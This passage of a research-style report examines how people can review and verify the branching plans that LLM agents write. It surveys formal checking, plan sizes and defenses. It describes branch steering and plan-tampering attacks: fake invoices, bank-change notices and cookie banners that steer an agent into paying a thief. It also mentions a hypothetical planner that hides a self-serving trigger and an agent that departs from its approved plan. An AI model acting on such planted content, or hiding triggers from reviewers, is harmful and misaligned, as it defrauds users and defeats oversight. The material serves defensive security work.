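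Lee and colleagues had 12 people use the full system and versions with parts removed. They report that the full system improved usability, satisfaction and the perceived quality of the plans. They did not measure whether participants became better at catching bad plans, and the tasks mostly involved schedules and sequences rather than plans with branches.

The tick box also has a weakness, because the user approves an English sentence while the checker enforces a formula. One of VeriPlan's templates translates "When the morning alarm goes off, the coffee machine will start" as

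G (morningAlarm → F startCoffeeMachine).

F means "in this state or some later one", so a machine that starts a week after the alarm satisfies the rule. A user who ticked the English version would probably not expect that.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how often a fully automatic translation leads to the right verdict. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers. Each plan became a formal model and its goal became an LTL formula, and a checker called NuSMV decided whether the plan was valid. With GPT-5, 6.9% of the translations were unusable, and the verdict was right for 95.9% of the rest, or about 89% of all plans if the unusable translations count as failures. GPT-4o did much worse, with 34.6% of translations unusable and only 52.1% of the remaining verdicts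 correct.

A checker can reach the right verdict from a wrong translation. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's model of a plan passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. Dantas and colleagues report a more direct measurement from another benchmark, Planetarium, which compares translations of planning problems with reference versions. GPT-4o's output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that current models would do better. But a checker by itself can detect only errors of form, so it won't warn a reviewer about the remaining errors of meaning.

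### Showing people what the checker found

A counterexample helps only if the reviewer understands it. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) gives some evidence on this. It presents EUDebug, a tool for smart homes and online services whose users write rules such as "if I leave work, lock the office door". EUDebug turns the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from triggers to actions, and from an action to any other trigger it sets off. The tool warns about loops, contradictory actions and duplicated actions, and can simulate the rules involved step by step.

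Fifteen students with no programming experience entered 12 prepared rules that contained five problems. After each warning, they chose whether to keep the last rule and explained why. They could also open the simulation:

| Problem | Discarded the rule | Explained it correctly | Opened the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp turns on and off at once | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Leaving work locks the door, which arms a camera, which unlocks the door | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
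| One lamp turns on twice, in different ways | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| One song produces two tweets | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| A photo is reposted forever | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

With the office door, everyone made the safe choice, but four people considered only the last rule in their explanations and missed the chain of three. None of the four had opened the simulation. Someone who misunderstands a fault in this way might repair the wrong line. The loop was hardest to understand, and all three people who kept it misunderstood it.

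The study had no group without the tool, so it does not show how many problems the students would have found without it. People misread such rules in several well-documented ways even when the rules are not chained. The results suggest that a warning alone may be enough to make a reviewer reject a plan, but that correcting the plan requires following the whole path. Participants opened the simulation for only 28 of the 75 warnings, so a review tool should probably show the path automatically.

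### Proofs for plans written as code

A developer can also write a conditional plan as a short program and prove things about it. A proof is a logical argument rather than a list of states, and a proof checker tests every step. The argument can cover all possible invoice amounts at once, so nobody has to divide them into ranges. Such proofs used to take far too much work for routine use. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

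In that project, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No person could review that much text, but nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The reviewer only has to trust the checker, which is a small program.

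An invoice plan is tiny compared with these libraries, so the effort of proof is unlikely to be the main obstacle much longer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, when started at 239 specified points with inputs under 64 MB on a modeled computer. A payment program could meet that standard and still send money to a thief, because the guarantees don't cover who gets paid.

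Someone therefore has to state what the program should do, and automated systems often skip this. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. The verifier had checked such things as whether they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification, though this figure excludes programs with sensible requirements written directly into them.

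Requiring a specification reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires one, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. One cause is a specification that is too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The rule "Never pay an account that is not on file" fails to protect the company for much the same reason.

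Mathematicians can sometimes compare a specification with an accepted one. When a team of AI agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks, Anthropic used one program to check the proof and another to confirm that the theorem matched the statement in a standard mathematical library. No comparable reference exists for what a company wants from its invoice payments, so a person who knows the business has to read the properties.

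### When the model of the world is wrong

Even a well-chosen property is checked only against a model of the world. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work at a company that sells verification, but their point does not depend on that. Category Labs, which is verifying the software behind the Monad blockchain, uses one of its own features to show how a proof about a design can miss a fault when the code departs from that design.

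The agent can also depart from the plan, as the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often did. A proof about the invoice plan guarantees nothing if the agent doesn't follow it. Xavier and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantees may fail if the software changes the graph during a run and nobody rechecks the graph.

A trigger that needs judgment is harder to check. Suppose the bank-details branch begins "if the change is genuine", and the simplest model makes this trigger true exactly when the change is genuine. The checker can then prove that the branch never pays a thief, but only because the modeler assumed that the agent never misjudges a change. A more realistic model represents two facts separately: whether the change is genuine, and whether the perception model classifies it as genuine. The checker then finds a path on which the change is fraudulent, the perception model classifies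 it as genuine, and the agent pays.

A proof about the plan does not make the perception model more accurate. PRISM handles probabilities, so a designer could give the model's judgment an error rate of, say, 2% and compute the risk of a bad payment. But an attacker will look for forgeries that the model misjudges, so the measured rate would no longer apply.

It is better to prove properties that hold regardless of the perception model's output. If the bank-details branch ends in "ask" instead of a payment, the agent itself never pays a new account, even if the perception model is wrong every time. Requiring a person's approval before any payment to a new account has a similar effect, and Agentproof's search can check that no path skips the approval. Limits enforced while the agent runs can provide some of the same protection.

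### Proof compared with a second language model

A simpler option is to ask another language model to read the plan and look for faults. Ramani and colleagues tested a version of this by asking the same models to judge the plans without translating them. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the usable formal translations, and took about a third as long. GPT-4o also did better when it judged the plans directly, at 80.4%.

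Most of GPT-5's extra errors with the formal check were rejections of valid plans. Invalid plans made up 0.6% of those it accepted with the formal check and 0.4% of those it accepted by direct judgment, so the two methods were nearly equal on the error that would matter most to a reviewer. The plans were short sequences, in which a capable model can follow every step, so the results don't show how well a model would judge a plan with a trillion paths. A checker with a suitable graph can still cover every path in such a plan.

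In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe another study in which one language model criticized household-robot plans and a second revised them. At best, the critic found 90% of the faults and raised no false alarms. They rate the study at high risk of bias, and warn that a model that produces unsafe plans may justify them when asked to review its own work. A different model might miss some of the same faults. At Category Labs, a proof about the code exposed a fault that Claude had missed in ordinary review.

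Unlike a model checker, a language model can flag problems that nobody thought to forbid, which is an important advantage. It might flag that the invoice plan never phones the supplier, or that it would pay the same bill twice. A model checker would find neither problem without a suitable property and a model of the process that includes phone calls and repeated invoices. It therefore makes sense to have a language model propose the properties and a checker search for violations. A person should still read the list of properties, because a language model that failed to account for duplicate invoices when it wrote the plan may omit them again from the list.

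## The size and quality of branching plans that agents write

A language model's plan for an ordinary desktop task has about forty branches, ten times as many as the invoice plan, and more than 200 lines of code. The most detailed counts come from Foerster and colleagues, whose planner writes the whole plan before the agent looks at the screen. They and others have also measured how many tasks agents complete with such plans. A reviewer needs both the plan sizes and the completion rates, because the plans that are quickest to read often fail.

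### One cycle of a running plan

The planner receives the user's request and a list of functions, and writes a program in a language similar to Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a line needs information from the screen, such as a description of the page or the position of a button, the interpreter calls the perception model and stores the answer for later lines to use, without ever passing it to the planner.

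Foerster and colleagues instruct the planner to write plans as cycles of observing, verifying and acting. In one example, GPT-5 wrote a plan for the task "Browse the natural products database". To observe, the program asks the perception model whether the screen shows a website, an empty search page or the desktop. To verify, another model call compares the description with predictions that the planner wrote in advance, such as that a browser is showing a website. Each comparison returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. To act, the interpreter follows the branch whose prediction returned OK. If the screen shows a website, it finds the site's own search box, clicks it and types the query. If the screen shows the desktop, it opens a browser first. If no prediction fits, it tries the browser's address bar anyway.

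The program also checks whether each click worked and treats UNKNOWN as success. That does little harm when the click was meant to close a cookie banner. In the invoice plan, the same rule would let the agent record a payment as made when it could not tell whether the payment had gone through.

### Forty branches instead of four

Foerster and colleagues analyzed 886 plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They compared them with 242 plans for AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking and travel applications. Agents in AgentDojo have typed tools, which are functions with a fixed name and declared inputs, such as one that sends an email when given a recipient, a subject and a text. The analysis counted each if-statement as a branch:

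| Average per plan | Typed tools | Computer use, basic instructions | Computer use, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Computer-use plans are larger than plans for typed tools. A typed tool does the same kind of thing every time, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so the planner has to prepare for each screen that might appear. Chrome tasks needed 52 branches on average, and LibreOffice Writer tasks needed 23. In any given run, about half the steps are unused fallbacks, but the reviewer has to read every step because nobody knows beforehand which ones will run.

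In the typed-tool plans, 79% of the branch conditions depended only on values inside the plan, such as a counter. In the computer-use plans, 9% did, and about 61% of the branches depended on a model's report about the screen, which a reviewer cannot know in advance.

If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each outcome of each branch, the average typed-tool plan would take just over a minute to review and the average computer-use plan about 13 minutes, not counting time spent considering how the branches combine. Automations in everyday use are smaller. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) analyzed 10,803 templates for n8n, a tool for building automations from connected steps. The median template had 17 steps and no loops, and the median longest path was eight steps.

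Foerster and colleagues remark that people could inspect or approve the plans before execution, but they did not test this with anyone. The whole program exists in advance, and much of it is housekeeping, so a reviewer could skip the cookie-banner routines and look for the lines that pay for, send or delete something. In a computer-use plan, however, those lines are clicks. A click may be labelled "Open natural products database site", but the label records only what the planner intended, because the perception model supplies the click's position at run time.

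The natural products plan, which the paper presents as a good one, also contains a mistake. Near the end, after checking that a suitable page is open, the program has a model judge whether the task is done, then reports success regardless of the judgment. Software that compares the two sides of every branch would find the mistake immediately, but a person who has already read 200 lines may see a final check and assume it affects the outcome.

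Having read one computer-use plan may be only limited help in reviewing another for the same task, because the two can look similar and still behave differently. When Foerster and colleagues generated three plans per task, the plans used similar tools in similar proportions, but on average only about 4% of the distinct paths in a pair of plans appeared in both. For typed tools, the overlap was 39%.

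### What committing in advance costs

An agent with a committed plan cannot revise it after seeing the screen. Foerster and colleagues measured the cost on OSWorld, with a new plan for each attempt. In the table, a task counts as completed if any attempt so far succeeded. The perception model was UI-TARS, a small open model, in the first two columns and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the third:

| Attempts allowed | All 339 scorable tasks | 60 tasks UI-TARS had solved reactively | 109 tasks Claude had solved reactively |
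|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 41.7% | 28.4% |
| 2 | 20.6% | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| 4 | not run | 58.3% | 56.0% |
| 5 | not run | 65.0% | 56.9% |

The last two columns include only tasks that the same model had already solved once as a reactive agent. They somewhat exaggerate the loss, since the reactive agent might not solve all of them again. The first column is a fairer comparison because UI-TARS also tried the same 339 tasks reactively, solving 17.7% in one attempt. With a committed plan, it did slightly worse on the first attempt and better only with retries. The paper reports an improvement from 24.4% to 29.0%, but this compares one reactive attempt with three attempts using a committed plan, and both figures count 30 tasks without automatic scoring as successes.

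Retries are a problem for plan-level approval because every attempt runs a different program. Someone has to approve each program, and someone has to identify which attempt succeeded.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, compared newer models on 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that adds typed tools. Both kinds of agent had up to five attempts:

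| Model operating the computer | Planner for the committed plan | Reactive agent | Committed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-5 | Sonnet-5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS (7B) | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | GPT-5 | 23.8% | 32.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 | 30.7% | 33.2% |

When the same model did both jobs, committing in advance lowered performance by 12 to 17 percentage points. The system also restricts what each branch may do, to defend against attacks. These restrictions probably explain little of the drop, since they blocked legitimate actions in only four of 138 harmless runs on another test set.

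The small models gained because a much stronger model did their planning. On a sample of 20 tasks, UI-TARS completed two when it planned for itself and four as a reactive agent. OpenCUA-32B completed one when it planned for itself and six as a reactive agent. The table has no row for GPT-5 working reactively, so it doesn't show how much performance GPT-5 loses by committing to a plan.

Results differed widely between applications, which the averages don't show. Sonnet-5 completed 35 of 47 spreadsheet tasks reactively but only 14 with a committed plan, probably because the right steps depend on what the spreadsheet contains. In the code editor VS Code, it completed more tasks with a committed plan (18 of 23) than reactively (14).

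### Missing branches and vague requests

Foerster and colleagues found that weaker planners leave out fallbacks for unexpected screens and lack good strategies for navigating complicated applications. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 within five attempts, and the weakest completed four. Some planners, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote such similar plans each time that retrying rarely helped. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may write plans that cover more situations, although Sonnet-5's results show that the difficulty remains.

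Vague requests make the problem worse. One OSWorld task reads "Increase font here", which leaves a planner that cannot see the screen to guess what "here" means. The natural products task began on drugs.com, but the request did not name the site. The right page was several clicks down, under a list of drug categories. GPT-5's plan first searches the website that is already open. If the results look irrelevant, it searches the web for other databases, and its last check accepts any natural products database. That fallback can finish the wrong task and report success. A reviewer who knows what the user wanted could catch this, but someone who only checks that every failure has a fallback would not.

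One remedy is to ask the user before committing to a plan. Zingrillo and colleagues' system does this when a plan needs a security-critical value that neither the request nor an authorized source supplies. The user's answer can also shorten the plan, because the planner no longer has to prepare for every possible value.

A planner can also guess what it doesn't know and leave out the branch. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested this in two text-based worlds, a set of nine-room mazes and a simulated household. Some agents planned only as far as their observations allowed. Others guessed the missing facts, wrote an unbranched plan to the goal, and replanned when an action failed. Success rates were similar, but in the mazes the guessing agents had far more failed attempts. When they received accurate statistics about the layouts,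 the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious agents.

In the mazes, the models also treated these statistics almost as facts. If one room lay west of another 83% of the time, a model might write its plan as if this were always true. The researchers had told the agents to fill in missing facts, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do so unprompted. But it does show that reviewers should check short plans for unstated assumptions. For example, an invoice plan with no line about changed bank details may depend on their never changing.

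Asking the planner for fewer branches is therefore a risky way to make plans readable. Plans written with basic instructions averaged 11.3 branches and completed 18.3% of the 60 UI-TARS tasks within three attempts, while the longer plans completed 58.3%. The longer plans also benefited from other advice on using applications, so the extra branches may not explain the whole difference. In Zingrillo and colleagues' sample of 20 tasks, the small models likewise wrote shorter programs than GPT-5, and more of their programs failed to parse.

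### Merging five plans into one

Since a second or third plan often succeeds where the first failed, Zingrillo and colleagues tried combining the alternatives in a single program. The planner, which still cannot see the screen, writes five candidates from the same request: one favors typed tools, one avoids them, one follows the usual menus, one checks that each action is feasible before taking it, and one verifies progress after each step. A final call merges them into a program that keeps the different routes as fallbacks.

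With separate plans, GPT-5 and UI-TARS completed 78 of the 361 tasks on the first attempt and another 55 on later attempts. With the merged plan, they completed all of the original 78 and 27 of those 55 on the first attempt, which raised first-attempt completion from 21.6% to 29.1%. Five separate attempts completed more tasks, at 36.8%. Planning cost $0.59 per task with merging, compared with $0.33 for the standard method.

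Zingrillo and colleagues do not report how long the merged programs were, but Foerster and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate. Five average-sized plans with nothing in common would merge into a program of about 1,065 lines and 200 branches, which would take more than an hour to read at ten seconds per outcome. Shared routines would shorten the program, perhaps considerably.

Separate retries also require a lot of reading. By these figures, an agent that stops at its first success or after five failed attempts would submit about four plans per task on average, each needing its own approval. Merging them into one plan leaves a single decision, but the reviewer has to read every fallback even when the first route would have worked.

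Merging separate plans also creates sequences of actions that none of them contains, because a fallback starts from wherever the failed route left off. Suppose one route pays an invoice through the supplier's website and another by bank transfer. If the website times out after taking the payment, the merged plan may pay again by bank transfer, just as a retry loop could pay twice. The reviewer should check that each fallback first finds out what the previous route has already done.

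### Plans made of named operations

The length of a plan and its chance of success both depend on the steps available to the planner. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that agents should call typed functions such as "search for products" instead of clicking. One call returns every matching product, however the website arranges its pages, so the program's length depends on the logic of the task rather than the number of screens that might appear.

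Six annotators examined all 860 tasks in their version of WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites. They judged that someone could write a suitable program in advance for every task, and that 81% of the tasks would need no language model at run time. They made these judgments without running an agent, and they assumed that every website offers a complete set of functions, but the interface of WebArena's discussion forum supports only a third of the forum's tasks.

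Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, wrote the missing functions by hand for four of the websites and ran 581 tasks. Averaged over three models, programs written in advance completed 77.8% of tasks, reactive agents with the same functions completed 66.7%, and reactive agents with only a browser completed 55.1%. Committing in advance therefore does not always reduce performance. The advantage over reactive agents with the same functions was 23 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of this advantage may come from the setup, since the planner worked inside a coding agent that could test its program on simulated responses, while the reactive agents called the models directly.

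Such programs should be easier to review, although Chow and colleagues did not test this on people or report how long the programs were. Only 13 of the 627 programs called a language model, so ordinary code evaluates nearly all the triggers. The steps also have meaningful names. Reordering a past purchase in a browser takes one click on a "Reorder" button, but with typed functions the program has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item, fill in the shipping and billing details and submit the order. A reviewer has more to read but can judge each step.

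An earlier version of the system wrote its plans as structured lists of operations and conditions, which might suit a reviewer who cannot read code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these plans completed an average of 66.9% of tasks across the four websites, compared with 82.4% for full programs. A readable summary generated from the program might avoid that loss, but the reviewer would then have to trust the summary.

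These results also depend on repairs that would have taken place after approval. When a program fails, the planner can rewrite it up to three times, using restricted error messages that contain no website content. To avoid asking the user to approve every rewrite, a company could compare the versions automatically and ask again only if the new one adds an operation or changes an input or trigger.

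## Attacks that make the wrong branch run

The approved invoice plan already contains a branch that updates the bank details and pays, so an outsider who can edit the supplier's page only has to make that branch's condition true. Foerster and colleagues identified this kind of attack and named it branch steering.

### Control flow and data flow in the invoice plan

Suppose someone plants a note on the supplier's page telling the agent to email the company's customer list to an outside address. An agent with a committed plan has control-flow integrity, which means it cannot obey the note because the plan has no such step.

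Now suppose the note is a false announcement that the supplier has moved banks, with a new account number. The agent updates the file and sends the money to a thief. Control-flow integrity holds because the agent took only approved actions, but data-flow integrity is missing in two places. The outsider chose the branch and supplied the account number that fills the blank in it.

The order of the triggers happens to protect the company somewhat, because the outsider also needs an invoice that fails both amount tests. Foerster and colleagues find that serious attacks generally require more conditions to be met. One false report from the perception model during a routine step is enough to send an agent to the wrong website or make its task fail. Diverting a payment requires a plan that already includes a payment, at least two false reports that are consistent with each other, and an agent that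 is logged in at that moment. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something. Most plans for everyday browsing lack these steps, but a plan for paying invoices has to include a payment.

### Checking what the agent sees

Foerster and colleagues tested two defenses that check the perception model's report before the plan uses it. In the first, another model compares the report with the page's underlying structure, the list of buttons, links and frames from which the browser draws the page. In the second, an independent model also looks at the screenshot and judges whether the report fits both the picture and the instruction. This second check was based on earlier evidence that an image made to fool one model seldom fools another.

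They tried the checks against fake cookie notices placed inside advertisements. Almost every web plan includes a routine for dismissing cookie notices, which makes it an easy routine to exploit. They also ran the checks on 17 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each:

| | Comparison with page structure | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms on browser tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
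| False alarms on other tasks | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The two checks were tested on different versions of the attack, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. Ten runs are also too few for precise estimates. Nearly all the false alarms were real cookie notices that the checker flagged as fake. The agreement check more than tripled the cost of the commercial models, from $5.40 to $18.37 for the 17 tasks.

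Both checks have a basic weakness. Some advertising formats let the advertiser supply code that becomes part of the page structure, so the checker compares the attacker's picture with the attacker's own description of it. The agreement check failed against an image altered to make the perception model give a false answer with a plausible reason. The second model accepted that answer, even though the researchers had tuned the check to favor security, which caused many false alarms.

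Stricter checks would catch more attacks but interrupt more honest work. If outsiders attacked one task in a hundred, then at its measured rates the agreement check would raise about 35 false alarms for every real one, and a person receiving them would probably soon stop looking closely. Foerster and colleagues found a more promising approach by examining attacks that failed. Some failed because the plan searched only for a particular type of element, such as a button, which a simple image advertisement cannot create. A planner can therefore prevent some attacks by making its searches of the screen more specific.

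### How often branch steering works

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark for these attacks. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medication doses. They ran some tasks with several attacks, for a total of 199 cases. Ordinary computer-use agents could attempt 74 of these. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a reactive agent and 89.5% of the time against an agent with a committed plan, a difference of about four cases.

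Committing to a plan therefore gave almost no protection against false information, although it is a strong defense against injected instructions. Both agents used UI-TARS, a small model, to read the screen. A stronger model might recognize more of the fakes, but these two figures can't show how many.

In attacks meant to introduce an action outside the plan, the agent with a committed plan failed 89% of the time, as often as the reactive agent, even though control-flow integrity should have prevented this. This is probably because the plan fixes the clicks but not what they do. If the perception model picks the wrong place to click, an approved click can carry out an unapproved operation.

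### Limiting what each branch can do

The defense that Zingrillo and colleagues propose, COBRA, does not depend on recognizing fakes. It limits the damage a branch can do when the agent believes one. For the invoice plan, it would work like this:

1. The planner writes the branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. It has seen no outside content from the current run.
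2. Ordinary software parses the program. It records each branch, the value that its trigger depends on, and any destination that the plan names.
3. The planner attaches limits to each branch. The first branch might be allowed to contact only the company's bank, and to pay only $10,000 to the account on file.
4. During the run, the perception model must report the invoice amount as a number or state that it cannot see one. Ordinary code compares the number with the purchase order and selects the branch.
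5. Software between the agent and the network checks every web request and tool call against the selected branch's limits. It blocks a request to pay $40,000 when the limit is $10,000, and it also blocks any request whose values it cannot establish.
6. When the agent leaves a branch, the permissions of that branch expire. A branch nested inside another remains subject to the outer branch's limits as well.

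Expiry matters when permissions that are harmless alone become dangerous together. If an agent kept its permission to edit supplier records after finishing one invoice, an outsider could exploit it during the next. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off only the expiry rule, all ten attacks designed to test it succeeded.

COBRA would get the missing account number in the bank-details branch by asking the user before the run or by using an authorized source, such as the company's own supplier register. It rejects a number that comes only from untrusted content. This would stop the theft, but it also removes most of the branch's purpose, since someone has to confirm the new account anyway. The theft could still succeed if the user's request treats the supplier's page as the authority on bank details, as the invoice plan arguably does. A reviewer should therefore ask where the agent may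 get the value for each blank in a plan.

COBRA also does not prevent a false report from selecting a branch. Someone who alters a $10,000 invoice to read $10,500 can still make the "pay and notify" branch run, and the payment would satisfy every limit. The company would lose $500, though the money would go to its usual supplier.

None of the 199 attacks in STEER-Bench succeeded against the complete system. On harmless tasks, the system kept 97% of the performance of the unprotected committed-plan agent using the same models. It blocked a few legitimate actions, all in tests of successive or nested branches, where limits can combine too strictly. To confirm that the attacks were real threats, Zingrillo and colleagues disabled the protection that each group of attacks targeted, and 87.6% of the attacks then succeeded.

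An attack counted as successful only if its harmful action broke the limits in force at that point. The absence of successful attacks is therefore strong evidence that the software enforces its limits, but weaker evidence that the planner sets the right ones. If the planner wrote "any account" instead of "the account on file", the software would have no account restriction to enforce.

### What the limits miss

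Zingrillo and colleagues also tested COBRA on four benchmarks by other teams. They considered 1,259 of the 1,312 attacks to be within its scope, and COBRA blocked all 1,259, but some of those results depended on a detailed description of the website.

Without a list of a site's operations, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In one benchmark, it stopped the five attacks that involved another site but none of the 14 that requested a different operation on the allowed site. With a list, it stopped all 19. The list would matter on a bank's website, where paying an invoice and raising the payment limit may both be requests to the same address.

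Few websites publish such lists. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts one, and its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on ordinary websites. They intend the site's owner to correct the draft before the user approves it. The defense therefore requires the reviewer to approve a description of each site as well as the plan, and to approve the description again whenever it changes.

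Other gaps remain even with a complete list:

- A dishonest server can receive a legitimate request and do something else with it. In 13 of 1,223 attacks on tools, the harmful call was identical to the honest one, so COBRA could not tell them apart.
- The checks do not cover the meaning of free text. A polite comment and an offensive one can be identical requests apart from their wording.
- A checkout request may list the items without the total. To enforce "if the price is under $500, buy", the agent then has to trust the price on the screen, which could come from a lookalike in an advertisement.
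- Email programs and applications that write directly to local files can bypass the two channels that COBRA monitors.

A company can catch some hidden effects, at least in its own database, by checking results instead of requests. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that makes a change provisionally, records everything that changed as a result, and makes it permanent only if the outcome matches what the application approved. In the paper's example, an agent marks an invoice as paid and the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved, so EffectMatch cancels both changes.

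In tests on 206 business tasks, the method preserved all 618 correct runs and let none of the deliberately introduced errors become permanent. Those tests used saved correct runs to define the approved outcome. The method also stopped every mismatch on twelve tasks where the researchers worked out the right outcome independently. It is less useful when an outside bank or supplier is involved, because the company may learn what happened only after an irreversible payment.

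*AgentArmor* works without a complete plan. It builds a graph of the agent's run, showing which information influenced which action, and checks the graph against security rules before each tool call. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success to 3% while completing about 1% fewer tasks. The 3% is not comparable with COBRA's zero, because AgentDojo mainly tests injected instructions. AgentArmor also assumes that tools report their results honestly, so it too is vulnerable to a dishonest server.

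### Should approved plans be secret?

Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the plan, while Zingrillo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how COBRA works but cannot see the plan or adapt to it. COBRA's perfect score therefore doesn't cover an attacker who has read the plan and searched it for a branch with loose limits. Such an attacker still couldn't make the software ignore a limit.

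Keeping a plan secret may help, since branch steering is easier for someone who knows the triggers, but Foerster and colleagues give good reasons to think that outsiders can guess much of a plan. A website supports a limited number of tasks, agents use similar tools, and planners tend to solve problems in similar ways. Two complete plans for the same task usually share few paths, but an attacker may need to predict only one common routine, such as the one for cookie notices.

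An invoice plan would be especially hard to keep secret because a company uses it repeatedly. A supplier could discover the 5% tolerance by sending slightly inflated invoices and seeing which ones the company pays. The supplier could then add $490 to every $10,000 invoice without falsifying anything on a screen. A yearly limit on total overpayment would contain the loss even if the supplier knew the limit.

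Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A business procedure makes a poor key because it is neither random nor easy to replace. Keeping a plan secret also makes oversight harder, because auditors and other employees may need to read it. A company has no reason to publish its plans, but a reviewer should approve only a plan that would still be acceptable if the supplier had a copy.

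Both teams assume the planner is trustworthy. An agent with its own aims could write a trigger that looks harmless to the reviewer but comes true when the agent wants it to, and none of these experiments tested for that.

### Facts that change after approval

An attacker may also wait until after the approval and then change something the plan depends on. Such changes often happen by accident too. When a fact changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it, security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

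In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the agents were deciding what to do. In one task, the user wanted a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price was $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked "buy". All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that identified a button by its name rather than its position often coped with changes in layout, but this did not protect them against changes in price.

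A conditional plan has an advantage here because it tests its triggers during the run, not when the reviewer approves it. But seconds can still pass between the test and the action, particularly if a model has to find the right button first. Jiang and colleagues' defense monitors the page and checks for changes immediately before each action. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, though a page with constantly changing advertisements could cause many unnecessary alerts.

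Another option is to combine the check and the action. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, judged that 56 of 66 ordinary agent tasks could go wrong because of a gap between the two. They merged risky pairs of tools into single operations, which cut the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Together with two other defenses, this reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence only from 12% to 8%, so most of the benefit came from leaving an attacker less time. The evidence is still thin, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists only two papers on the problem.

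None of this helps when the plan doesn't test a relevant fact. Suppose the company blocks a supplier for fraud an hour after someone approves the invoice plan. The plan has no trigger for blocked suppliers, so the agent pays. In EffectMatch, each approval applies to one execution and to the records as they were when it was given, so blocking the supplier cancels the approval. The company has to decide which records count, because an approval that lapsed whenever any record changed would be useless.

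### Changes to plans, tools and files

An attacker can change the plan itself while it waits to run. Agents often store their plans on the user's device or with another company. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) found that tampering with a stored plan got past defenses that had stopped malicious instructions on web pages, and succeeded up to three times as often as comparable attacks through prompts. An agent that rereads its plan from unprotected storage may therefore follow a version that no reviewer has seen.

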